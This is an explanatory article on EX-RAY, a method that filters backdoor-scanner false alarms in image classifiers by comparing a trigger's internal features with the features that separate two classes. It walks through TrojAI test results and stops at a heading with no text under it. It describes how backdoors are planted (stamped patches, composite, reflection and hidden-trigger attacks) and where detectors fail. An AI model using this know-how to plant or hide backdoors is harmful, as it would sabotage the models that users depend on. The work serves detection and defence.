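# EX-RAY and the problem of telling injected backdoors from natural ones

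## Why backdoor scanners raised false alarms on clean models

EX-RAY reduces false alarms in the search for image classifiers with planted backdoors. A separate program, a backdoor scanner, searches a trained model for a pattern that makes the model give wrong answers. When the scanner finds one, EX-RAY checks whether the pattern looks like something an attacker planted or like something any clean model of the same classes would contain. In the second case, EX-RAY treats the model as clean. Liu, Shen and colleagues at Purdue and Rutgers presented the method in *EX-RAY* (2021), when well-regarded scanners were flagging hundreds of clean models. They revised the work for CVPR 2022, a computer vision conference, under the title *Complex Backdoor Detection by Symmetric Feature Differencing*.

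A backdoor, or trojan, is a hidden behaviour in an otherwise accurate model that makes it give an answer of the attacker's choosing when the input contains a certain trigger. The trigger can be a patch of pixels, a colour filter over the whole picture or an object in the scene. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the idea with a model that reads handwritten digits. The attacker takes some of the training images, such as a batch of 7s, stamps a white square in the bottom right corner of each and changes their labels to 4. A model trained on the altered dataset learns to read digits, but it also learns that a white square means 4. Here 7 is the victim class, whose stamped images the model gets wrong, and 4 is the target class, the wrong answer it gives. An attacker can also stamp images of every class, so that the model reads any digit with the square as a 4.

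An ordinary accuracy test will not expose a backdoor. Wang and colleagues planted one in a digit classifier, using a 4×4 square as the trigger. The model still classified 98.54% of clean test images correctly, compared with 98.88% for a version without the backdoor, and it assigned 99.9% of images stamped with the square to the target class. IARPA's *TrojAI* page, which describes a US intelligence community research programme, gives a more dangerous example of a classifier that separates soldiers from civilians, which an attacker has trained to label anyone with a military patch as a civilian.

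An injected backdoor is one that somebody put into a model, whereas a natural backdoor turns up in a clean model, one whose training data and procedure nobody tampered with. Natural backdoors cause the scanners' false alarms.

### How a scanner looks for a trigger

Someone who receives a finished model typically has the model, a handful of clean images, and no idea what the trigger might be. Trigger inversion is a way to recover a trigger by optimization. Neural Cleanse, an early and fairly simple version, looks for the smallest change that pushes images into each class, then checks whether one class needs a suspiciously small change. If the attacker's square covers 16 pixels, then changing 16 pixels is enough to push any digit into class 4. Pushing every digit into class 3, which has no such shortcut, should take a much bigger change.

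To do this, Neural Cleanse describes a trigger with two unknowns. One is a pattern Δ, a full-size image of colours. The other is a pixel mask m, a grid with one number between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Stamping the trigger on an image x gives a new image x′:

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

Where m is 1, the pattern replaces the original pixel. Where m is 0, the pixel stays as it was, and values in between blend the two. Because m can vary continuously, a computer can improve it by gradient descent, in the same way that it trains the model. For a candidate target class y, the search is then for the m and Δ that minimize

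ℓ(y, f(x′)) + λ · |m|

over the available clean images. Here f is the model's prediction and ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the model does not answer y. The first term therefore rewards triggers that work. The second is a penalty on size: |m| is the sum of all the entries in the pixel mask, and λ sets how much each bit of area costs. Without the penalty, the optimizer could simply paint over the whole picture. Wang and colleagues adjust λ as the search runs, so that the trigger still flips more than 99% of the images while it shrinks.

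The scanner repeats the search for every class, recovering one trigger for each, and compares the triggers' sizes. It scores each trigger by dividing its distance from the median size by the median of all these distances (scaled by 1.4826, a constant that suits a normal distribution). The scanner treats an unusually small trigger as a sign of a backdoor, so it counts a class as infected if its trigger is smaller than the median and scores above 2.

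The method worked on the models in the original paper, where all six infected models scored above 3 and all their clean counterparts scored below 2. In the digit model, the recovered trigger had a size of 12, against 16 for the real one, and sat in the same corner. But in an infected face recognition model covering 1,283 people, the rule flagged 23 uninfected classes along with the infected one. Wang and colleagues did not think this mattered much, since those classes really were easier to reach than the rest and a user might want to know that. Flagging uninfected classes is a bigger problem in a clean model, because it makes the model look infected.

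Searching every class is slow, so *ABS* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2019) narrows the search by stimulating single neurons inside the model to find those that raise the score of one particular class whatever the input image. It then inverts triggers only for the strongest candidates (ten per model in the original tests) and heavily penalizes any trigger above a maximum size set by the user.

### The models of TrojAI round 2

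Six infected models are few compared with the thousands that the TrojAI programme supplied. NIST, the US standards institute, built the test models. Each round of the competition mixed clean and trojaned models, and the teams had to tell them apart. The round 2 training set, which NIST released in August 2020 as part of its *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2020), holds 1,104 image classifiers, 552 clean and 552 trojaned.

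Each model sorts pictures of made-up traffic signs into 5 to 25 classes. A sign is usually a coloured shape with a symbol in the middle, and it is pasted onto a photograph of a road. According to NIST's *image-classification-aug2020* page, the models span 22 architectures, from the small SqueezeNet to the 152-layer ResNet, and all of them classify more than 99% of images correctly. Half of the trojaned models (276) respond to a polygon stuck on the sign, and the other 276 to an Instagram-style filter over the whole image. A backdoor may affect one class, two classes or all of them. Teams got 10 or 20 clean example images per class.

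The accuracy requirement was meant to keep detectors from confusing badly trained models with trojaned ones. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) explains that a network that keeps mistaking one category for another may have a trojan or may just be badly trained, and a detector cannot easily tell which. The requirement only partly solved this problem. False positives remained "a major issue" throughout the programme, and teams had to build filters to remove them. In round 2, most teams could not get above 0.80 on the competition's measure of detection accuracy, the area under the ROC curve, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

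### Why size does not settle it

For the size rule to work, planted triggers have to be small and everything else has to be large. Neither is reliably true.

Even a clean model has natural triggers, because any two classes differ in some way and some change will always turn one into the other. Pasting a picture of a junco, a small songbird, over 80% of any photograph will very likely make the model answer "junco", and nobody would call that a defect. But the change can be far smaller. Liu, Shen and colleagues took a clean model trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and recovered a 25×25-pixel patch that makes the model classify 78% of hummingbird images as "junco" when it sits in the top left corner. Enlarged, the patch shows what look like the eyes and beak of a junco. It would cover about 1.2% of the usual 224×224-pixel ImageNet input, and the squares that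 Wang and colleagues planted on purpose covered roughly 1%, so size alone does not distinguish the two.

The ABS paper had already reported a similar problem in clean models trained on the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 collection, where a pattern resembling deer antlers sent up to 80% of inputs to "deer". Most of the deer in that collection have antlers, and the models had learned to use them. The same paper shows that the optimizer can land on a natural feature even when a model has a planted backdoor. Liu and colleagues trojaned a model so that a yellow rectangle meant "airplane" and then ran Neural Cleanse on it. Depending on the random starting point, the search found something close to the rectangle 60% of the time and something like a wing the other 40%. Both patterns are fairly small and lead to "airplane", and the formula has no term that distinguishes a rectangle from a wing.

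Traffic signs make false alarms more likely because two signs can be nearly identical. Clean model #123 in round 2 has two classes that are both blue octagons and differ only in the small symbol at the centre. To turn one into the other, ABS generates a small patch that resembles the missing symbol. Both ABS and Neural Cleanse report this model as trojaned. ABS also finds a small patch in trojaned model #7, where the attacker used a purple polygon, and correctly reports a trojan, so the size of the patch can't be used to tell the false alarm from the real backdoor.

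As Liu and colleagues point out, scanners that measure a model's sensitivity to small disturbances instead of using inversion also raised false alarms, because classes that look alike are sensitive to disturbance whether or not anyone planted a backdoor.

Planted triggers can be large. Nobody sees a trigger until the attack happens, so an attacker has less reason to keep it small. Against one CIFAR-10 model, Neural Cleanse detected every trigger that covered up to 4% of the image, 40% of those that covered 6%, and none above that. In the 276 round 2 models with polygon triggers, the polygons ranged from 85 to 3,200 pixels, or about 0.2% to 6.4% of the 224×224 input. Triggers in other attacks can be much larger. In a composite attack, which mixes the ordinary features of two or more classes, a butterfly somewhere in a photograph of a cat can make the model classify it as "bird". Any butterfly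 works, and it can take up a good part of the picture.

To catch large triggers, a scanner has to search for large patterns, and the larger the pattern it can use, the easier it is to find one that works on a clean model. When Liu and colleagues raised the maximum trigger size for ABS in steps from 400 to 3,200 pixels, false alarms rose throughout. At 3,200 pixels, the size needed to cover the largest polygons in the round, ABS could flag more than 400 of the 552 clean models. Neural Cleanse was not much better. It flagged 332 of the clean models (60%) and 180 of the 252 models with polygon triggers (71%), so a flag was only weak evidence of a backdoor.

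Liu and colleagues estimate that up to 40% of the clean models in round 2 had natural backdoors that were hard to tell from injected ones. That figure depends on how large a trigger the scanner may use and on how the models were trained. The round 2 models had no adversarial training, in which a model is trained on inputs deliberately altered to mislead it, and natural triggers are common in models without it. IARPA added adversarial training in round 3 to push the classes further apart.

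### Why the difference matters

A scanner that finds a working trigger in a clean model has, in a sense, found a real weakness. But Liu and colleagues give three reasons for distinguishing injected backdoors from natural ones.

The most obvious problem with flagging natural backdoors is the number of false warnings. Any model that can tell hummingbirds from juncos may have a natural backdoor between them because the birds are similar, and it makes little sense to blame the model or its maker. People expect a virus scanner not to flag harmless software, and Liu and colleagues want model scanners to meet the same standard.

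Another reason to tell injected backdoors from natural ones is that users should respond to them differently. They should discard a model with an injected backdoor because it is malicious. They can still use a model with a natural backdoor, with some care, if they know which classes it easily confuses and have some protection for when it does. Liu and colleagues suggest that publishers of trained models release measures of how similar the classes are, so that users know this from the start.

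The last reason to distinguish injected backdoors from natural ones is that it affects how a model can be repaired. Training a large model is expensive, so an owner may prefer to fix a faulty one. An injected backdoor responds to something that does not belong in the data, and further training on suitable examples can remove it. A natural backdoor between two similar classes, such as cats and dogs, reflects a real ambiguity that further training can hardly remove. If the two classes do not look alike to a person, the more likely cause is a data set in which some feature appears too often, such as antlers in the deer images, and the remedy is better data.

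The second reason is the weakest of the three because it treats natural backdoors as tolerable. Reese and colleagues note that attackers could exploit natural trojans just as they exploit planted ones, which blurs the line between a flawed model and an attacked one. Someone who wants the model to classify hummingbirds as juncos can use the 25×25 patch without having touched the training data. EX-RAY clears a model if the trigger relies on the same internal features that already separate the two classes. That result identifies the weakness as natural but does not show that the model is safe.

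## How EX-RAY compares a trigger with the difference between two classes

EX-RAY takes a trigger that an upstream scanner such as ABS has recovered and compares the internal features the trigger works through with those that separate the victim class V from the target class T in ordinary images. Its decision does not depend on the trigger's size.

The comparison rests on Liu and colleagues' claim that in a backdoor attack, features from outside the target class cause the wrong answer. In the composite attack with the butterfly, the model answers "bird" in response to features of cats and butterflies, none of which belong to birds. The junco patch instead worked through features of the target class itself. The claim is an assumption about attackers, since an attacker could build a trigger out of pieces of the target class.

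EX-RAY makes the comparison inside the model, on feature maps. A feature map is the output of one channel in a hidden layer, and EX-RAY treats each one as a single feature. Comparing pixels would be hard because objects sit in different places in different photographs, so subtracting one picture from another mostly measures how badly they line up. Recovered triggers also tend to look like noise. In one face recognition test, ABS recovered a trigger from a trojaned model and another from a clean model, and the two were equally hard for a person to interpret.

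### Exchanging features between two images

EX-RAY splits the model in two at a chosen hidden layer. The part before the split, g, turns an image into a stack of n feature maps, and the part after it, h, turns those maps into a class. The whole model is F(x) = h(g(x)).

A mask M holds one number for each feature map. (The pixel mask in Neural Cleanse is a different object, with one number for each pixel.) In the strict version of the method every entry is 0 or 1, where 1 means "exchange this map" and 0 means "leave it alone". For an image a of class V and an image b of class T, the mask has to satisfy both of these conditions:

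h(M · g(a) + (1 − M) · g(b)) = V

h(M · g(b) + (1 − M) · g(a)) = T

The mask M must also have as few nonzero entries as possible. The upper line starts with the T image's maps, replaces the selected ones with those of the V image, and requires the rest of the model, h, to classify the result as V. The lower line does the reverse and requires T. If a layer has five maps and M selects maps 3 and 5, then h runs once on b's maps 1, 2 and 4 with a's maps 3 and 5, and once on a's maps 1, 2 and 4 with b's maps 3 and 5. Liu and colleagues call the search for the smallest mask that meets both requirements symmetric feature differencing.

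If the model classifies both images correctly, some mask always works. A mask of all ones exchanges everything, so h receives the complete maps of the other image. That mask doesn't isolate what distinguishes the classes, so the definition uses the smallest mask that works.

The definition borrows from the philosopher David Lewis's counterfactual analysis of causation, in which an effect depends on a cause if the effect would occur with the cause and would not occur without it. Suppose a face recognition model has classes for two people, V and T, who differ only at the nose. The model classifies V's photographs as T when they are given T's nose, and T's photographs as V when they are given V's nose. Neither switch happens without the exchange. Exchanging the mouths along with the noses would also switch the classifications, but the mouths are unnecessary, so the smallest mask leaves them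 out.

There can be more than one smallest mask. If exchanging the eyes alone also switched the two faces, then "nose" and "eyes" would be equally good solutions, and a search could return either. This causes a problem later, when EX-RAY compares two masks from separate searches.

### Searching for the mask

There are 2ⁿ possible masks for n feature maps, or about 10³⁰ for 100 maps, which is too many to try. Liu and colleagues therefore let each mask entry take any value from 0 to 1, so that gradient descent can adjust it. A value between 0 and 1 mixes the two maps. With 1 for the nose, 0 for the eyes and 0.5 for the mouth, the two faces exchange noses, keep their own eyes and each get an equal blend of the two mouths. Such a mask means that the nose alone was not always enough and that the mouth supplied the rest.

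Relaxing the mask also means that the search minimizes the sum of the mask's entries instead of the number of nonzero entries, so exchanging ten maps at 0.1 each counts the same as exchanging one map completely.

For a pair of images a and b, the search minimizes

L(a, b) = sum(M) + w1 · ce1 + w2 · ce2

The term ce1 is the cross-entropy loss between the model's output and the answer V after V's selected maps are put into the T image. The term ce2 is the same loss for the opposite exchange, with T as the answer.

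During the search, the weight w1 is large whenever ce1 is above a threshold α, so the optimizer mainly works to make the exchange succeed. Once ce1 falls to α or below, w1 becomes small and the optimizer goes back to shrinking the mask. The weight w2 depends on ce2 in the same way. The default α is 0.1, which for a single image means that the model gives the required class a probability of about 90%. The mask can therefore shrink until one of the exchanges starts to fail, when the large weight reverses the shrinking.

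Every mask entry starts at 1, so the search begins with a mask that is certain to work and removes what it can. It runs for 400 rounds of the Adam optimizer, a standard form of gradient descent, at a learning rate of 0.05. Liu and colleagues show the process on clean model #4 from TrojAI round 2, where two signs look alike and ABS finds a small patch resembling the target's central symbol. They run one search between the two classes and another between the victim images with and without the patch. Both masks thin out to a few ones and some fractions, and they resemble each other throughout the search.

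A single pair of images may differ in ways that have nothing to do with their classes, so ideally one mask would work for every combination of a V image and a T image. With k images of each class, there are k² pairs, or 100 when k is 10. EX-RAY reduces this to k pairs by shuffling both sets and matching them so that each image appears once. It adds up the loss over these pairs and searches for one mask that works for all of them. The result depends partly on the shuffle, and the mask may fail on pairs that the search never tried.

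The choice of layer also affects accuracy. In tests on the round 2 clean models and those with polygon triggers, accuracy was 88.3% at the second-to-last convolutional layer, 86.1% at a layer in the middle of the model, and 83.0% at the last convolutional layer. At the last convolutional layer, EX-RAY detected only 141 of the 276 trojaned models, compared with 198 one layer earlier. This is probably because, that close to the output, all inputs the model classifies as T produce similar activations, whether they are real T images or contain the trigger.

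### Comparing the two masks

EX-RAY runs the search twice for each trigger t. The first search compares clean images of V with clean images of T and produces the mask M1, which describes how the model normally tells the classes apart. The second compares clean images of V with the same images after the trigger is added, which the model classifies as T. The resulting mask, M2, describes what the trigger changes. The second search doesn't require shuffling because each image is already paired with its own copy with the trigger.

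The trigger can be a filter instead of a patch, in which case the procedure uses filtered copies instead of stamped ones. The research group's code repository, PurduePAML's *Exray*, has a separate function for each type of trigger.

If the trigger is natural, the two masks should have a lot in common. The overlap test requires

sum(min(M1, M2)) > β · min(sum(M1), sum(M2))

On the left, min(M1, M2) takes the smaller of the two mask values for each feature map, so a map counts only to the extent that both masks include it. The right side is the total of the smaller mask multiplied by β, which is 0.8 by default. Roughly, the overlap between the masks must be more than 80% of the smaller mask.

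In this made-up example of the arithmetic, a layer has five feature maps, and EX-RAY examines two triggers, P and Q, between the same two classes.

| Feature map | M1 | M2 for trigger P | Shared by M1 and P | M2 for trigger Q | Shared by M1 and Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
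| Sum | 2.1 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 0.1 |

For trigger P, the smaller mask adds up to 1.9, so the threshold is 0.8 × 1.9 = 1.52. The overlap of 1.8 exceeds it, so P is natural. P works through maps 3 and 5, which the model already uses to separate the classes. For trigger Q, the threshold is 0.8 × 2.0 = 1.6 and the overlap is only 0.1. Q works through maps 1 and 4, which are not part of M1, so it looks injected.

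Because the formula uses the smaller mask as its reference, a natural trigger can use some of the differences between two classes without using them all. For example, a patch that imitates a junco's beak need not also imitate its feathers. But the formula also passes the reverse case, in which the trigger's mask contains all of M1 and much more. The 2021 version by Liu and colleagues describes the idea more narrowly, as a check on whether the trigger's features are a subset of the class differences.

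The formula's result also depends heavily on shrinking the masks properly. If M1 stayed at all ones, it would overlap with all of M2, and every trigger would be classed as natural. A search that stops too early therefore errs towards calling triggers natural.

Two masks can also fail the overlap test when the trigger is natural. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the random pairing, searches that get stuck on a poor solution, and the small number of clean images. Several masks may also be equally small, so one search may settle on the nose and the other on the eyes. For such cases they added a cross-check, which tests whether each mask works in place of the other, regardless of whether the two look alike.

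The cross-check uses M2, the trigger's mask, to exchange features between clean V images and clean T images. It then uses M1, the mask for the classes, to exchange features between V images and their stamped copies. Writing g(V) for the feature maps of all the V images, and V+t for the stamped ones, the four conditions are:

Acc(h(M2 · g(V) + (1 − M2) · g(T)), V) > γ

Acc(h(M2 · g(T) + (1 − M2) · g(V)), T) > γ

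Acc(h(M1 · g(V) + (1 − M1) · g(V+t)), V) > γ

Acc(h(M1 · g(V+t) + (1 − M1) · g(V)), T) > γ

Acc is the share of images that end up in the class named after the comma. The threshold γ is 0.8, so at least nine out of 10 images have to switch as intended in each of the four cases. Trigger Q would most likely fail, because if ordinary V and T images look much the same in maps 1 and 4, exchanging those maps between them changes very little.

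EX-RAY clears a trigger if it passes either the overlap test or the cross-check. Adding the cross-check can therefore only clear more triggers, whether natural or injected. On the round 2 models with polygon triggers and the clean models of that round, adding it cut false positives from 33 to 19 and correct detections from 206 to 198. Accuracy rose from 87.6% to 88.3%.

EX-RAY labels a model as trojaned if any trigger recovered by the upstream scanner fails both tests, and as clean otherwise. In the TrojAI experiments, ABS supplied an average of 8.5 triggers per model, and EX-RAY took about 12 seconds to check each one. EX-RAY cannot examine a planted trigger that the upstream scanner misses.

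The defaults α = 0.1, β = 0.8 and γ = 0.8 come from the CVPR version. An appendix to the 2021 version swaps α and γ, apparently by mistake, since its main text also gives γ as 0.8. Only β affects accuracy much. On the same round 2 models, accuracy was 83.6% with β at 0.7, peaked at 89.0% with β at 0.85 and fell to 82.9% at 0.95. A low β makes it too easy for injected triggers to pass as natural, and a high one rejects natural triggers whose masks don't match closely enough. Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point when Liu and colleagues varied α from 0.1 to 2.4, and likewise when they varied γ from 0.7 to 0.95.

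### Why the exchange has to work in both directions

A simpler method would require only that copying features from T images into V images makes the model classify the V images as T, because the upstream scanner searches only for triggers that change the model's classification from V to T.

An image can stop looking like V without gaining any features typical of T. If T is the model's next most likely class, suppressing the features that made the model predict V is enough to change the prediction to T. A trigger-inversion search may therefore find a patch that adds T's features or one that neutralizes V's, and both can occur in a clean model.

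Suppose two invented signs are identical except that V has a star in the middle and T has an arrow. The scanner finds a patch that covers the star, which makes the model answer T. A one-way search between V and T may need only the "arrow" feature map, because adding a strong arrow is enough to change the answer from V to T. A one-way search between V and the stamped V images returns the "star" map, because copying its weakened values changes the answer. The two masks have no feature maps in common, so a clean model looks trojaned.

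M1 changes when the exchange must also work in the opposite direction, turning a T image into V. The mask must carry over every feature the model needs to classify an image as V, including the star. M1 then contains both the star and the arrow, and M2 contains the star, so the overlap test passes.

The problem occurred in clean model #18 from round 3. ABS found a patch between two of the model's classes that resembles the central symbol of the target sign. Liu and colleagues computed one-way masks for the two classes and for the trigger. Both masks turned V into T, yet they shared only one entry. The symmetric masks for the same model had a lot in common. This is only one model, but the one-way versions were also less accurate than the full method in every TrojAI round that Liu and colleagues tested.

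### Why simpler comparisons fall short

Comparing the model's internal activations on stamped images and real T images would take less computation than using masks. The activations should be more similar for a natural trigger, which carries features of T, than for an injected one.

Liu and colleagues tried this on trojaned model #7, with the purple polygon, and clean model #123, with the two blue octagons. They averaged each feature map over the images and took the L2 distance (the square root of the summed squared differences) between the stamped V images and the T images. The distance should have been larger in the trojaned model, but it was 0.59 there and 0.74 in the clean one. A plain L2 distance counts every feature map, including those that don't affect whether the model answers V or T, and differences in these can outweigh differences in the maps that do.

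An obvious fix is to compare only the important features. Attribution methods estimate how much each part of a network contributed to an answer. Liu and colleagues used one of them, DeepLift, to find the top 10% of neurons for the T images and for the stamped images, then measured the distance over the neurons on both lists. The distance was 0.22 for the trojaned model and 0.21 for the clean one. The order is now right, but the gap is too small to be useful.

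According to the paper, attribution finds the features that matter for recognizing a class, which are different from the features that matter for telling it apart from another. In model #123, a feature that responds to blue octagons could be very important for both signs, so it would rank high on both lists but be useless for deciding between them. Symmetric feature differencing leaves such a feature out, because exchanging it between two blue octagons changes nothing.

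The masks separated these two models, since M1 and M2 had little in common in the trojaned model but largely agreed in the clean one. Liu and colleagues traced the strongly active feature maps in M2 back to the parts of the image that activated them. In model #7, the highlighted area coincided with the purple polygon. These maps were strongly active whenever the trigger was present and had low activation on clean images of either class. They were missing from M1 because exchanging maps with low activation in both classes has no effect, so the penalty on size removes them.

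In model #123, the highlighted area covered the trigger in the stamped images and the target sign's distinguishing features in clean T images. The trigger and the real sign activated the same part of the network. Liu and colleagues found similar patterns in a few other models, but the sample is too small to show how often the masks match the visible features this closely.

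## What the tests showed, and where EX-RAY failed

The largest test of EX-RAY used the training sets of TrojAI rounds 2, 3 and 4, for which the correct labels were public. Liu and colleagues set ABS to search for fairly large triggers, up to 900 pixels in round 2, 1,600 in round 3 and 1,200 in round 4, so that it would miss few trojaned models. This produced hundreds of false alarms, which EX-RAY then had to remove.

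The training sets for rounds 3 and 4 each had 504 clean and 504 trojaned models. For a given trigger size, ABS raised fewer false alarms in round 3, which used adversarial training, than in round 2. It raised the most in round 4, because the number of clean example images fell to between two and five. With so few images, a scanner can easily find a patch that happens to work on all of them. A round 4 trigger could also depend on its position on the sign, and a model could have several backdoors.

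To detect filters, ABS searches for a small transformation to apply to the whole picture, which differs from how it handles patches. Liu and colleagues therefore scored polygon and filter backdoors separately, against the same clean models. The table shows three of the six resulting sets. Each cell gives the number of trojaned models caught, the number of clean models wrongly flagged, and the share of all models classified correctly.

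| Method | Round 2, polygons (276 trojaned, 552 clean) | Round 3, filters (252 trojaned, 504 clean) | Round 4, polygons (143 trojaned, 504 clean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABS alone | 254 / 218 / 0.710 | 213 / 334 / 0.528 | 137 / 355 / 0.442 |
| ABS + occlusion | 173 / 24 / 0.847 | 78 / 66 / 0.683 | 85 / 52 / 0.830 |
| ABS + one-way EX-RAY | 157 / 19 / 0.833 | 134 / 27 / 0.808 | 102 / 56 / 0.850 |
| ABS + EX-RAY | 198 / 19 / 0.883 | 149 / 39 / 0.812 | 105 / 53 / 0.859 |
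| Calling every model clean | 0 / 0 / 0.667 | 0 / 0 / 0.667 | 0 / 0 / 0.779 |

Occlusion, which estimates how much something matters by blanking it out, was the best attribution method in all three sets. The one-way row shows the better of the two EX-RAY versions that exchange features in only one direction.

On the round 2 polygons, EX-RAY cut ABS's false alarms from 218 to 19 and raised the chance that a flagged model was trojaned from 54% to 91%. The 91% figure depends on a third of the models being trojaned, far more than anyone would expect outside a competition. If only one in 100 were trojaned, the same error rates would give ABS more than 40 false alarms for each correct one, and EX-RAY about five.

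### Reading the headline figures

The 2022 abstract reports that EX-RAY removes 78–100% of false positives, increases false negatives by 0–30% and improves accuracy by 17–41%. The 100% and 0% figures both come from a side test on 24 ImageNet models, seven of them trojaned, where EX-RAY removed all seven of ABS's false positives without losing any correct detections. On the TrojAI models, it removed 78–91% of the false positives.

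The "0–30%" is the share of ABS's correct detections that EX-RAY wrongly rejected. On the TrojAI models, it ranged from 15% to 30%. The worst case was the round 3 filters, where ABS caught 213 of 252 trojaned models and EX-RAY cleared 64 of those. This raised the number of missed models from 39 to 103, or about four in 10 trojaned models. Accuracy gives equal weight to missed backdoors and false alarms, but a user worried about sabotage may consider a missed backdoor worse.

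The gains in accuracy look smaller when compared with the last row of the table. Most models in these sets were clean, so calling every model clean would have been more accurate than ABS on four of the six TrojAI sets. The biggest gain, almost 42 percentage points on the round 4 polygons, is large mainly because ABS's accuracy was 0.442. EX-RAY's 0.859 is only eight points better than calling every model clean. The margin is a much more convincing 22 points on the round 2 polygons.

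EX-RAY had the highest accuracy in all six TrojAI sets, though sometimes by very little. On the round 2 filters, it scored 0.874 and DeepLift, an attribution method, scored 0.869. Attribution did far worse on the round 3 filters, where even the best version was barely better than labeling every model clean. The one-way versions came closer to EX-RAY's accuracy. Requiring the exchange to work in both directions raised accuracy by five points on the round 2 polygons but by less than two in each of the other sets, and on the round 3 filters the difference was three models out of 756. These results give only modest support to the argument for symmetry, though it may well be right.

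Liu and colleagues also chose the trigger sizes after looking at how ABS behaved on these same models. In each round, they chose the size that gave EX-RAY its best accuracy among the three they tried, so the results in the table probably overstate its accuracy slightly. The other sizes lowered accuracy by about three points at most. The filter search has a similar setting, which limits how much a filter may alter the picture. Loosening it in round 3 raised detections from 149 to 178, but also raised false alarms from 39 to 90.

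### The leaderboard and other scanners

The TrojAI leaderboard is a better check on this kind of tuning, because the organisers ran each entry on models the teams had never seen. Liu and colleagues tuned their settings on the training sets, as the rules allowed, before submitting their entry.

Detectors in TrojAI gave each model a probability of being trojaned. TrojAI ranked entries by cross-entropy, which penalises confident wrong answers most heavily. Answering 50% every time scores 0.693, and the programme's target was half that, 0.3465. ABS alone scored 0.685 in round 2, about the same as always answering 50%, and 0.894 in round 4, which is much worse.

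With EX-RAY added, the cross-entropy scores in rounds 2, 3 and 4 were 0.324, 0.323 and 0.322, and the areas under the ROC curve were 0.892, 0.900 and 0.902. The team placed first in rounds 2 and 4 and second in round 3, 0.023 behind the leader on cross-entropy. These results are probably the strongest evidence for EX-RAY, since most teams in round 2 could not get above 0.80 for the area under the ROC curve.

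First place in round 4 depended on the choice of measure. Reese and colleagues later averaged the good submissions from that round, which came from only two teams. Ten detectors from the Purdue and Rutgers team had the better average cross-entropy (0.326 against 0.368), meaning they gave better probabilities. Four from a team led by the research institute SRI had the higher average on the ROC measure (0.912 against 0.902), meaning they were slightly better at ranking trojaned models above clean ones.

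EX-RAY can also work with other upstream scanners. On the round 2 polygons, adding it to Neural Cleanse raised accuracy from 0.483 to 0.732 in the results table, though the paper's text gives 44.7% and 70.8%. False alarms fell from 332 to 73, and detections fell from 180 to 127. The combination caught only about half of the 252 trojaned models, because Neural Cleanse missed many and EX-RAY discarded some that Neural Cleanse had caught.

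SRI's scanner was a much better starting point, because it already had a trained classifier to weed out false alarms. On 304 held-out models, EX-RAY cut the scanner's false alarms from 17 to 9 and lost one detection out of 120. Accuracy rose by only 2.4 points, but EX-RAY lost fewer detections here than in any other TrojAI test.

On a single graphics card, ABS took an average of 337 seconds per model, and EX-RAY added only 95.

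### From removing false alarms to finding large triggers

In 2021, Liu and colleagues presented EX-RAY as an add-on rather than a stand-alone defence, so they did not compare it directly with complete scanners. The 2022 version uses essentially the same algorithm for a different purpose, detecting backdoors whose triggers are large or change from image to image. It moves most of the TrojAI results to an appendix.

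Because EX-RAY makes the final decision, the limit on trigger size no longer has to be low to keep false alarms down. In the tests on composite attacks, it was as high as half of the image. The combined system can therefore find backdoors that ABS would have missed, even though EX-RAY itself only clears triggers.

Besides composite attacks, Liu and colleagues tested two others. In a reflection attack, the trigger is a faint second picture laid over the first, as if someone had taken the photograph through glass. In a hidden-trigger attack, the trigger is never visible in the training images. The attacker subtly changes correctly labelled images of the target class, and the model learns from them to connect the trigger with that class.

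| Attack | Models per test | ABS accuracy | ABS + EX-RAY accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composite, five datasets | 20 trojaned, 20 clean | 58–70% | 83–88% |
| Reflection on CIFAR-10, three settings | 20 trojaned, 20 clean | 55–65% | 80–85% |
| Reflection on ImageNet, three settings | 17 trojaned, 17 clean | 59–68% | 80–85% |
| Hidden trigger on ImageNet | 17 trojaned, 17 clean | 68% | 85% |

This comparison is fair because ABS had the best size limit that could be found for it. The 2021 version was much less fair because it used only five or six trojaned models per attack and set ABS's limit so high that ABS flagged nearly every clean model and scored 20–32%.

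The tests are small. One model changes the accuracy by about 2.5 points, and a result of 34 right out of 40 is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 71% to 93%. The three reflection settings on each dataset also share the same clean models, so they are not independent checks on false alarms. But EX-RAY improved on ABS in all 12 tests. Across the composite attacks, it caught 92 of 100 trojaned models, compared with 71 for ABS, and wrongly flagged 21 of 100 clean ones, compared with 45. That false alarm rate is still high, and far above the 3.4% on the round 2 polygons.

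The benefit of the looser limit is clearest with K-Arm, another scanner from the Purdue group. Alone, K-Arm found three of 20 composite backdoors on CIFAR-10. With EX-RAY it found 16, but false alarms rose from one to six. ABS with EX-RAY scored 85% on both composite and reflection attacks on CIFAR-10, while four other detectors scored between 50% and 73%. Liu and colleagues also report 82.5% on an attack that slightly warps the picture and 87.5% on one that generates a new trigger for each image.

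EX-RAY did badly in an outside test. In *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, Berta, Danner and colleagues (2026) ran the released EX-RAY code on backdoors that have no trigger pattern. The attacker trains the model to put a whole category of unrelated pictures in one of its existing classes, such as classifying fruit and vegetables as "horse". The main comparison used groups of 14 clean and 14 trojaned models that sort photographs into 10 classes.

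Each detector's score was the share of trojaned models it caught plus the share of clean models it passed, minus 1. Guessing gives 0 and a perfect detector gives 1. With 28 models, any score below about 0.3 could be luck. EX-RAY scored between 0.00 and 0.21, so at best it classified 17 of the 28 models correctly. On a more varied group of 50 models, it scored −0.04 or 0.08, depending on which example images it received.

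This is a harder problem than the one EX-RAY was designed for. EX-RAY assumes that some change to a victim image turns it into the target class, but here the attacker supplies a different image. K-Arm did no better. But Berta and colleagues singled out EX-RAY because it was the only earlier method they knew of that was claimed to detect composite attacks, which they consider a type of semantic backdoor. EX-RAY's success on butterflies in cat photographs did not carry over to pictures with no victim class.

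### Two ways the comparison goes wrong

Liu and colleagues describe two models that EX-RAY got wrong.

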